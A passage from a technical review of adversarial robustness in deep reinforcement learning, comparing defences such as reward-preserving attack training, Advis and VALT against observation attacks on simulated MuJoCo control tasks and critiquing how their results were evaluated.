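The preservation level f also affects whether the agent learns to avoid danger. In the earlier two-bridge example, the narrow bridge was worth 9.9 without an attack and 0 under attack, while the wide bridge was worth 7.9 and 6.9. If the adversary always uses its full allowance, the narrow bridge is worth 5.9 at f = 0.6 and the wide one 7.5, so the agent takes the wide bridge. Above f = 0.78, it takes the narrow one. If full-strength attacks destroyed all reward everywhere, then for any f above 0 the best route would be the same as without an attack. Schott and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum attack strength at which dangerous and safe routes still differ.

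The method splits each perturbation into a direction A and a strength h, giving s̃ = s + hA. The direction comes from a gradient through the critic and the actor. To choose the strength, the learner trains two more critics. The constant-strength critic estimates the return if the adversary uses the same h at every step, including the values under no attack and full attack. The adaptive critic, Q_f(s, h), estimates the return if the adversary uses h now and reward-preserving strengths afterwards.

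At each state, the adversary tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest for which the adaptive critic's estimate stays above the required level. It then draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution scaled so that only 1 per cent of draws exceed this limit. The average draw is about 22 per cent of the limit, so the agent trains mostly against mild attacks and occasionally against severe ones.

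### A lagging reference policy

The definition refers to an agent that has fully adapted to the attack, which doesn't exist during training. Schott and colleagues substitute a reference policy, a copy of the agent that moves a tenth of the way towards it after each training cycle. One cycle has five steps:

1. The agent acts under attack, with directions and strengths computed from the reference policy and the critics.
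2. The buffer stores s, a, h, A, r, s′ and the probability with which the agent chose a.
3. The agent trains on the new transitions with an algorithm such as SAC.
4. The learner updates the two strength critics on samples from the buffer.
5. The reference policy moves towards the agent.

The critics in step 4 estimate the reference policy's return, but the agent collected the data. Under observation attacks, these critics don't take the action as an input, so each sample needs the ratio

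w = π_ref(a | s + hA) / π(a | s + hA)

The denominator is the stored probability, and the learner computes the numerator from the current reference policy. The update for the adaptive critic then reduces

w · ( Q_f(s, h) − r − γ E[ Q_f(s′, h′) ] )²

The stored h is correct for the first term, because it is the strength that led to r and s′. The next strength h′ should not come from storage, because Q_f is the value when the adversary follows its current rule from s′ onwards, and that rule depends on critics that have changed since the agent collected the step. For example, the adversary may have used 0.05 at s′ when the agent was fragile and would now allow 0.17. Using the stored 0.05 would give the value of an attack that the adversary no longer makes. The learner instead averages Q_f over the current distribution of strengths, which also removes the noise of drawing a single h′. The constant-strength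 critic keeps h′ = h, because it estimates the value under a strength that never changes.

The pseudocode still reuses one stale item, the direction A. If a stored direction does less harm to the current reference policy, the critics overestimate the return at each strength and allow attacks that are too strong. The buffer for these critics holds only 100,000 transitions, which limits the problem. A learner could also recompute the direction for the numerator and keep the old one in the denominator, as in the combined ratio above, but the weights would vary more.

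Schott and colleagues give a version of this reweighting for attacks on dynamics, with the ratio π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s), but didn't test it. Because the critic takes the action as an input, a one-step target is correct without the ratio, which only makes the critic fit the reference policy's preferred actions more closely.

### The half-cheetah experiment

Schott and colleagues used only the half-cheetah task. They trained a SAC agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million under reward-preserving attacks, with three random seeds for each setting. They tested the trained agents at perturbation strengths from 0 to 0.2.

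Agents trained at preservation levels between 0.3 and 0.7 held up well over the whole range, and 0.6 gave the best results. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained with random strengths were more broadly robust, but their returns were generally lower than those of the agent trained at 0.6. At some strengths in the additional results, an agent trained for those conditions did slightly better.

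The evidence is narrow. Three seeds on one task can't show how often the method fails, and the same kinds of test were used both to choose the settings and to compare the methods. All the attacks were random or took a single gradient step, so the agents never faced a PGD attack or a learned adversary. The attack strength also limits the length of the whole perturbation, so a length of 0.2 spread evenly over the half-cheetah's 17 coordinates moves each by about 0.05. That is a third of the usual budget if both studies scale the observations the same way.

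The results support adapting the strength to the state. No comparison removed the importance ratio or used the stored next strength, so the results don't show how much either correction contributed.

### Adversarial Importance Sampling

Andam and colleagues introduced Adversarial Importance Sampling (Advis) in 2026. It uses importance ratios and episodes collected without an attack to estimate how a policy would perform under one. It needs no adversary or extra critic.

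Convex relaxation first bounds the mean action that any allowed perturbation could produce. Advis then asks how an attack could change the probability of each action the agent actually took. If the action was better than average, it places the policy's mean at the point within the bounds farthest from that action, which makes the action as unlikely as possible. If the action was no better than average, it uses the nearest point. The resulting worst-case probability goes into the ratio

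w = π_wc(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

For example, suppose a torque has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an attack can move the mean to anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, and the agent took the action 0.3. The ratio is 0.73 if that action was good and 1.17 if it was bad. The product of such ratios weights an episode's rewards, so the estimate accounts for attacks that continue over many steps.

Andam and colleagues go too far in describing their estimators as unbiased or consistent for the worst-case return, and Advis is better understood as a pessimistic training signal. The worst-case mean depends on the action, but a real attack must choose a single observation before the agent acts. In the same example, suppose good actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The formula gives them a total probability of 0.37 and the bad actions 0.84. These sum to 1.21, so they can't describe a policy, and over ten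 steps the excess multiplies to a factor of about 7. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the excess but leaves the good actions a probability of only 0.31, whereas the strongest real attack in this example leaves them 0.42.

The method uses most of the remedies for variance described above. It computes weights over windows of consecutive steps, caps them, and supports per-decision and weighted estimators. The attack budget starts at zero and reaches its full value after three quarters of training. The weighted estimators generally produced more robust agents than the unweighted per-decision one, perhaps partly because they remove the excess probability.

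The training loss is PPO's ordinary loss plus a term based on the estimate. The term can reward a high worst-case return, penalise any gap between the ordinary and worst-case returns, or penalise only a drop in return under attack. No version was best on every task.

Andam and colleagues trained every method with PPO for two million steps, using three seeds. The next table gives the natural return and the lowest return under any of their learned attacks. Radial, a method by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses the same worst-case probabilities as Advis, but only for one step at a time.

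| Method | Half-cheetah: natural | Half-cheetah: attacked | Hopper: natural | Hopper: attacked | Walker: natural | Walker: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
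| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis had the highest attacked return on all three tasks, but its natural return on the hopper and the walker was about a quarter lower than the smoothness penalty's. The comparison with Radial suggests that multiplying ratios over time helped on those two tasks but made little difference on the half-cheetah, where the gap of 83 is far smaller than the standard deviations of more than 500. The lead on the walker is also uncertain, because the attacked return there has a standard deviation of 1,463.

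Some of the leads also depend on the attack budget and the learning algorithm. Under a robust Sarsa attack on the hopper with a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.075, Advis scored 1,116 and the smoothness penalty 1,079. With A3C, another on-policy algorithm, they scored 996 and 992 on the hopper under the same kind of attack.

### What a replay buffer would change

Advis doesn't use a replay buffer. It trains on each batch of episodes and then discards it, as PPO does. Andam and colleagues leave other kinds of reinforcement learning to future work.

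With old data, the ratio would have to cover two changes at once:

π_wc(a|s) / π_k(a|s) = [ π_wc(a|s) / π(a|s) ] · [ π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ]

Here π is the current policy and π_k is the policy that collected the step. The first factor reflects the attack, and the second reflects the age of the data. If an attack can shift the mean of one torque by 0.4 standard deviations, the mean squared weight over a ten-step window is about 5. If the policy has also moved one standard deviation in the same direction since it collected the data, the mean squared weight rises to about 300 million.

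The buffer would have to store sequences of steps instead of separate transitions, along with the probability of each action when the agent took it. If the agent was under attack, that probability must come from the perturbed observation. The learner would also have to recompute the output bounds from the true states and decide again which actions were better than average, because both depend on the current policy.

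Advis assumes that the spread of the policy's actions doesn't depend on the observation, but in SAC it usually does. An attack could therefore change both the mean and the spread, and the learner would need bounds on both.

An off-policy learner can avoid the product of ratios by using a newly computed attack in the critic's target, as VALT does. This replaces variance in the weights with errors in the critic.

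## Robustness results on simulated control tasks

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how good the critics are in practice. Most of the evidence comes from four MuJoCo tasks in which a simulated body must move forward as fast as possible. Nakanishi and colleagues published the main comparison of off-policy methods on these tasks in 2025.

### Four tasks and eight attacks

The tasks differ in size, in attack budget and in how long each method trains.

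| Task | Observation coordinates | Torques | Budget ε | Steps: SAC, Robust-SAC, VALT | Steps: SAC-PPO | Steps: PPO methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 1.0 million | 6.0 million | 2–10 million |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.5 million | 5.5 million | 2–10 million |
| Walker | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 1.5 million | 6.5 million | 2–10 million |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 3.0 million | 13.0 million | 10–20 million |

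Each agent uses running statistics to rescale every coordinate of its observations to a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary perturbs the rescaled values. A budget of 0.15 therefore allows an error of 0.15 standard deviations, as that agent measured it. If a joint's speed varies twice as much for one agent as for another, the same budget allows twice the physical error. An agent that moves fast and irregularly may face larger errors than a slow one.

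On the hopper, walker and ant tasks, the agent earns about one point per step for staying upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent that stands still gets a return of roughly 1,000. The half-cheetah task has no such bonus, and a clearly negative return means that the agent ran backwards.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested every agent with eight attacks:

- Uniform random noise needs no knowledge of the agent.
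- MAD and a PGD attack on the agent's own critic each take ten gradient steps per observation, from a random starting point.
- Robust Sarsa trains several new critics for the finished agent and keeps the most damaging result.
- The testers trained two learned adversaries, PA-AD and the one from ATLA (called SA-RL when it serves as a test), with both PPO and SAC, which makes four attacks.

The PPO adversaries were trained in about seventy runs with different seeds and settings. Each SAC adversary was trained in four runs that differed only in the seed.

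### The 2025 comparison

The next table gives the natural return and the worst score. The last row shows the PPO method with the highest worst score on each task: ATLA on the half-cheetah and the hopper, WocaR on the walker, and PPO with a smoothness penalty (Robust-PPO) on the ant.

| Method | Half-cheetah: natural | Half-cheetah: worst | Hopper: natural | Hopper: worst | Walker: natural | Walker: worst | Ant: natural | Ant: worst |
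|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10,985 | −51 | 3,199 | 2,979 | 5,866 | 337 | 6,583 | −1,953 |
| Robust-SAC | 6,350 | 2,026 | 3,237 | 2,947 | 5,840 | 5,180 | 6,790 | 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 7,487 | 1,823 | 3,359 | 3,198 | 3,493 | 1,343 | 6,351 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3,297 | 3,212 | 5,901 | 3,442 | 6,332 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 | 3,584 | 3,228 | 2,986 | 5,604 | 4,981 | 6,719 | 2,757 |
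| Best PPO method | 5,082 | 3,504 | 3,484 | 1,806 | 4,579 | 3,791 | 5,543 | 3,196 |

The worst score alone can favour agents that do little, since a hopper that stands still under every attack would beat several published defences. The natural return alone doesn't show how fragile an agent is. Environment steps also matter because off-policy learning is meant to reduce the number needed, and neither the worst score nor the natural return would show that one method matched another's robustness with a third of the data.

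The half-cheetah results show why natural return, return under random noise and return under the worst attack should be considered together. Compared with SAC, VALT-EPS raises the worst score from −51 to 4,647 but lowers the natural return from 10,985 to 6,027. If a share p of episodes takes place under the worst attack found and the rest are undisturbed, SAC averages 10,985 − 11,036p and VALT-EPS averages 6,027 − 1,380p, so VALT-EPS is better only if p exceeds 51 per cent. SAC also scores higher under uniform noise, with 6,411 against 5,900. On this task, VALT-EPS makes sense for someone who expects a capable adversary or can't accept an occasional disastrous episode.

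The benefit of VALT-SOFT is much clearer on the ant task. Uniform noise cut SAC's return from 6,583 to 996, whereas VALT-SOFT kept a return of 6,552 under the same noise and had a slightly higher natural return than SAC. Robust-SAC's smoothness penalty was enough to keep its return at 6,117 under noise, but a learned adversary reduced it to 68.

Robust-PPO's worst score on the ant, 3,196, is higher than VALT-SOFT's 2,757, but Robust-PPO trained for 10 million steps and VALT-SOFT for only 3 million. Nobody trained VALT for 10 million steps, so we don't know whether longer training would have closed the gap. Nakanishi and colleagues also used recurrent networks for PPO wherever the published code offered them, and they suspect that this is why their Robust-PPO scores are higher than earlier ones. Their SAC agents, including VALT-SOFT, had no memory. A recurrent VALT agent would make the comparison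 fairer, since a single false observation doesn't identify the state.

On the walker, the simplest defence, Robust-SAC, did best. Its worst score of 5,180 beats both VALT-SOFT (4,981) and VALT-EPS (3,442), with almost no loss in natural return. The walker has the smallest perturbation budget of the four tasks. When perturbations are small, it may be that keeping the actions steady is enough and VALT's added pessimism helps less.

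### Why the hopper is hard to hurt

On Hopper, no attack lowered plain SAC's score by more than 220 points, and the worst scores of the five SAC-based agents were within 265 points of one another, so the task hardly distinguishes these methods. Ordinary PPO, by contrast, fell to 871.

Nakanishi and colleagues attribute this to SAC's entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2022 that maximising entropy protects an agent against certain changes in dynamics and rewards, and a false observation looks to the agent like a change in dynamics. But the proof doesn't cover attacks on observations, so it is only an analogy here and doesn't explain the result.

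The hopper's entropy target may matter more. SAC normally sets this target to minus the number of torques, which is −3 for the hopper. The hopper's scores swung widely during training with that value, so Nakanishi and colleagues raised the target to 0.2 for this task alone. The change makes the distribution of each torque about three times as wide. An agent that trains with such large random errors in its own actions has to learn a gait that tolerates them. Nakanishi and colleagues didn't test robustness with the usual target, so it is unclear how much of the hopper's resistance comes from this change.

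### A penalty chosen task by task

Both versions of VALT can run with or without the smoothness penalty. Nakanishi and colleagues tested each version both ways and put the more robust setting for each in their main results. The next table gives the worst scores for all four combinations.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS with penalty | 4,647 | 3,212 | 323 | 1,487 |
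| VALT-EPS without penalty | 2,416 | 1,391 | 3,442 | 741 |
| VALT-SOFT with penalty | 3,584 | 2,986 | 2,838 | 2,757 |
| VALT-SOFT without penalty | 3,329 | 650 | 4,981 | 74 |

The main table thus reports the better of two results, selected using the same attacks that produced the scores. SAC-PPO was handled the same way, but Robust-SAC has only one version. If the penalty were applied on every task, the worst score on the walker would be 323 for VALT-EPS and 2,838 for VALT-SOFT, both far below Robust-SAC. The advantage on the half-cheetah and the ant would remain. Without the penalty, VALT-SOFT nearly fails on the ant even when it isn't attacked, with a return of 3,293. One suggested reason is that a perturbation network can't learn useful attacks from a policy that responds erratically in 111 dimensions.

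### Attacks on the agent's own critic

Against agents with a SAC critic, a PGD attack on the agent's own critic is often as destructive as an adversary trained for millions of steps, even though the attack needs no training. It produced the worst score for 7 of the 20 SAC-based agents in the main comparison, while the corresponding attack on PPO's critic did so for none of the 20 PPO agents.

The difference comes from what the critics estimate. SAC's critic takes an action as an input, so the attacker can search for the false observation that leads the agent to take the worst action in the true state. PPO's critic rates only states, so the attacker can only search for an observation of a low-value state, and the agent's response to it may be harmless or even helpful. On the hopper, ordinary PPO had a return of 3,569 under this attack and 3,018 without it. *On the Tension Between Optimality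 and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the same pattern for penalised PPO, which scored 3,662 under a critic attack on the hopper and 3,518 without one.

How well the critic-based attack works on a SAC agent depends on how the agent's critic was trained. An ordinary critic is trained as if every later observation will be correct, so an attacker can use it to find damaging single mistakes but not damaging sequences of them. On the ant, this attack reduced plain SAC's score to −23, while a learned adversary reduced it to −1,953. Critics trained with an attack in their target learn which mistakes remain damaging when the attacks continue, and the attacker can use that information. For VALT-EPS on the half-cheetah and both VALT agents on the ant, no learned adversary did more damage than the attack using the agent's own critic.

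The comparison with PPO is slightly unfair to SAC, because SAC agents are tested with a strong attack that uses their own critic, and PPO's critic is not informative enough for this attack. Robust Sarsa partly corrects the imbalance, since it trains an action-value critic for any agent. Without the attack that uses its own critic, VALT-SOFT's worst score on the ant would be 3,088, close to Robust-PPO's 3,196.

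However, an agent that survives this attack can still be vulnerable to others. The VALT-SOFT Hopper agent trained without the penalty scored 3,478 under this attack, above its natural return of 3,310. Six of the other seven attacks also left its return above 3,200, but SA-RL trained with PPO cut it to 650, exposing a serious weakness that the agent's own critic had not captured.

### One agent and twenty episodes

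Each row of the comparison gives results for a single agent. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents per method and task, picked the one with the median performance, and ran it for 20 episodes under each attack, citing limited computing power. The median is a sensible summary of a typical run, but it doesn't show how often runs fail. On the ant task, usually about two of the eight VALT-SOFT runs settled on a poor policy, so someone who trains one agent has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a poor one.

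The spreads in the published table are standard deviations of one agent's returns over those 20 episodes, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. They are still large enough to cast doubt on several rankings.

| Comparison of worst scores | Difference | Standard error from the episodes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: VALT-EPS over VALT-SOFT | 1,063 | 42 |
| Walker: Robust-SAC over VALT-SOFT | 199 | 394 |
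| Walker: Robust-SAC over VALT-EPS | 1,738 | 572 |
| Ant: Robust-PPO over VALT-SOFT | 439 | 291 |
| Ant: VALT-SOFT over VALT-EPS | 1,270 | 391 |

Robust-SAC and VALT-SOFT are indistinguishable on the walker, and Robust-PPO and VALT-SOFT are nearly so on the ant. The other three differences are probably real for these particular agents.

An average score can also be one that few episodes come close to. VALT-EPS's worst score on the walker is 3,442, with a standard deviation of 2,428. A walker that finishes about half of its episodes at full speed and falls early in the rest would produce numbers like these.

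Taking a minimum over many attackers makes the noise worse. If seventy attackers are equally strong and the agent's returns have a standard deviation of 2,000, averages over 20 episodes have a standard error of about 450, and the lowest of the seventy averages will typically fall about 1,000 points below the true value. An agent with erratic returns therefore gets a lower minimum score than a steady one, even if both have the same expected return under attack. Running more episodes per attacker would reduce this error, and so would rerunning the strongest attacker on fresh episodes.

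All the SAC agents also used prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large critic errors more often. Nakanishi and colleagues found that it helped a little on some tasks and never hurt, but they didn't test its effect on robustness. It may have drawn stumbles and falls more often than uniform sampling would, which would ease the coverage problem.

### Strong attackers do not transfer

Testing against too few attackers can overstate an agent's robustness, because the tests may miss an adversary that beats it. A learned adversary has its own learning rates, entropy bonus and network design, and it learns a weak attack if these are poorly chosen. Testers have often assumed that settings that work against one agent will work against the next.

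Andam and colleagues tested this assumption in 2026. They trained PPO agents with six defences and attacked each with PA-AD adversaries in 432 configurations. For each defence, they took the strongest 5 per cent of configurations, about 22, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarities were low, so the settings that broke one defence mostly differed from those that broke another.

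For their main results they therefore attacked each agent with a much larger population:

| Attack | Configurations | Seeds | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 3 | 1,296 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 3 | 432 |
| Total | 776 | | 2,328 |

Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 attackers and often didn't report which settings they had tried. Testing six methods against the larger population, with 1,000 episodes for each attack, took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or nearly 1,400 per method.

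A search that uses less compute loses some accuracy. Andam and colleagues randomly sampled up to 56 Robust Sarsa settings at a time and never found a stronger attack than the full grid had, though larger samples came closer.

The choice of summary statistic can also change which agent ranks first. Of five agents, the one with the highest average return over all the PA-AD attackers failed catastrophically against a few of them. The minimum return exposes such failures, as does the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the return over the worst few per cent of attackers. At 1 per cent, these are the 23 strongest of the 2,328. On the walker, Advis had a higher CVaR than PPO with a smoothness penalty up to about 2 per cent, and a lower one beyond that.

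### What this implies for the earlier scores

An agent's lowest score against the attackers tested is an upper limit on its score against the worst possible attacker, and a smaller search gives a looser limit. Seventy runs is not a small number by the field's standards. If 5 per cent of all settings produce a devastating attacker, seventy random draws miss all of them only 3 per cent of the time, but if only 1 per cent do, the draws miss them about half the time.

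The SAC adversaries in the 2025 comparison are a weaker test because all four runs used the same hyperparameters, but they still determined some rankings. SAC-PPO's worst score on the ant, −354, came from PA-AD trained with SAC. Its next-worst score was 1,778, so without that attack it would have ranked above VALT-EPS. The published order of these two agents therefore depends on four training runs having exposed a weakness in SAC-PPO but not in VALT-EPS.

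Nakanishi and colleagues gave every agent the same number of attackers, which equalizes effort. But if the settings that make an attacker strong differ between agents, the attacks may not be equally strong. This makes the high scores the least certain, since a stronger attacker can only lower them. VALT's score of 4,647 on the half-cheetah could fall, while SAC's −51 already shows that SAC fails.

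Andam and colleagues based their finding on transfer on PPO agents. They also trained some agents with A3C, but none with SAC. Nothing in their argument is specific to PPO, and the VALT-SOFT hopper agent that only one of eight attacks could break seems to have the same problem. But nobody has yet attacked a VALT or Robust-SAC agent with thousands of adversaries.

### The same defence in different hands

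Several groups have tested PPO with the same defences and budgets, so comparing their results gives some idea of how reliable published scores are. The next table compares the worst scores that Nakanishi and colleagues reported in 2025 with those that Andam and colleagues reported in 2026.

| Defence | Half-cheetah: 2025 | Half-cheetah: 2026 | Hopper: 2025 | Hopper: 2026 | Walker: 2025 | Walker: 2026 |
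|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 2,839 | 3,796 | 1,528 | 1,129 | 281 | 401 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 343 | 1,806 | 869 | 2,359 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,934 | 1,020 | 615 | 1,625 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 1,566 | −89 | 1,575 | 596 | 3,791 | 185 |

Ten of the twelve scores are lower in 2026, and the ranking also changes. WocaR was the best of the four on the walker in 2025 and the worst in 2026. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports a third set of scores for the smoothness penalty, 1,286 on the hopper and 997 on the walker. It also reports a score of 79 for ordinary PPO on the hopper, whereas Nakanishi and colleagues found 871.

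The larger population of attackers is only one possible cause. The 2026 agents trained for 2 million steps in newer versions of the tasks, with small networks and no memory, while the 2025 ATLA agents trained for 10 million steps. Andam and colleagues also tested each defence by itself, whereas the 2025 ATLA agents for the half-cheetah and the hopper also used the smoothness penalty. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) suggest why such combinations work. Their limits on how much an attack can reduce return include the training term of Radial or WocaR alongside the smoothness penalty, so minimising only one of the two can let the other grow.

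Errors in shared code also make the results harder to interpret. Andam and colleagues found that the original code for the smoothness penalty makes the random noise in its search far too small early in training, when the budget is still small. The search then barely leaves the true state, where the gradient it follows is zero, so the penalty has little effect. Most later projects used that code and inherited the error. Nakanishi and colleagues built Robust-SAC from parts of the same implementations, so it may be affected, as may the penalty in VALT.

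The original WocaR code has different flaws. It computes the actions an adversary can induce with a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, and it omits the state importance weights that the paper describes. Nakanishi and colleagues used this code to train WocaR-PPO agents, then attacked them with budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. If they kept the default of 0.01, the agents were trained for perturbations 5 to 15 times smaller than those in the test.

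### Images, other benchmarks and real robots

As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the VALT experiments. The broadest new benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't include VALT. It puts 17 robust algorithms behind one interface and tests them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including false observations, altered actions, changed physics and delays. Its online methods against false observations, ATLA with and without a smoothness penalty, both build on PPO. It uses SAC as a reference and as the base for defences against other disturbances.

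Two of their offline methods are closer to the off-policy problem. One combines SAC with smoothing around the recorded states. The other adapts ATLA to a fixed dataset and trains an observation adversary alongside the agent.

In their results, robust methods beat ordinary ones on average, but both deteriorate markedly as the disturbances grow. The disturbance a method is meant to address isn't a reliable guide to which ones it handles well. An agent that withstands PGD attacks in the Ant task may therefore do no better than plain SAC when sensor readings arrive late, and an agent trained against a different disturbance may do better.

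On the DeepMind Control Suite, Wu and colleagues attacked only with forces. They tuned the maximum force for each task so that it was strong enough for the policy to learn robustness, but not so strong that the policy collapsed. Their scores can't be compared with results at the fixed observation budgets.

For images, the best evidence with a replay buffer is still from WocaR with DQN on Atari games, which have only a few discrete actions. Continuous control from images is harder in another way, because an agent that sees only pixels has no true joint angles to give its critic. It could store the clean image during training and treat that as the true state, but VALT has not been tested this way.

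The robustness of agents that plan with a learned model is also an open question. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on Dreamer agents, which learn a model of their environment and train their policy on imagined trajectories. One of its attacks, like the attack on PPO's critic, minimises the value that the critic assigns to the perturbed observation rather than looking for perturbations that cause bad actions. Dreamer agents also carry a memory from step to step, so a single false observation can mislead them many steps later.

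None of these comparisons includes a physical robot. The four-legged robot that learned to walk with SAC in about two hours trained without an adversary. Collecting attacked experience on such a robot would mean making it fall on purpose. An update-time attack would avoid those falls, but the buffer would then lack the states most important for training the critic.
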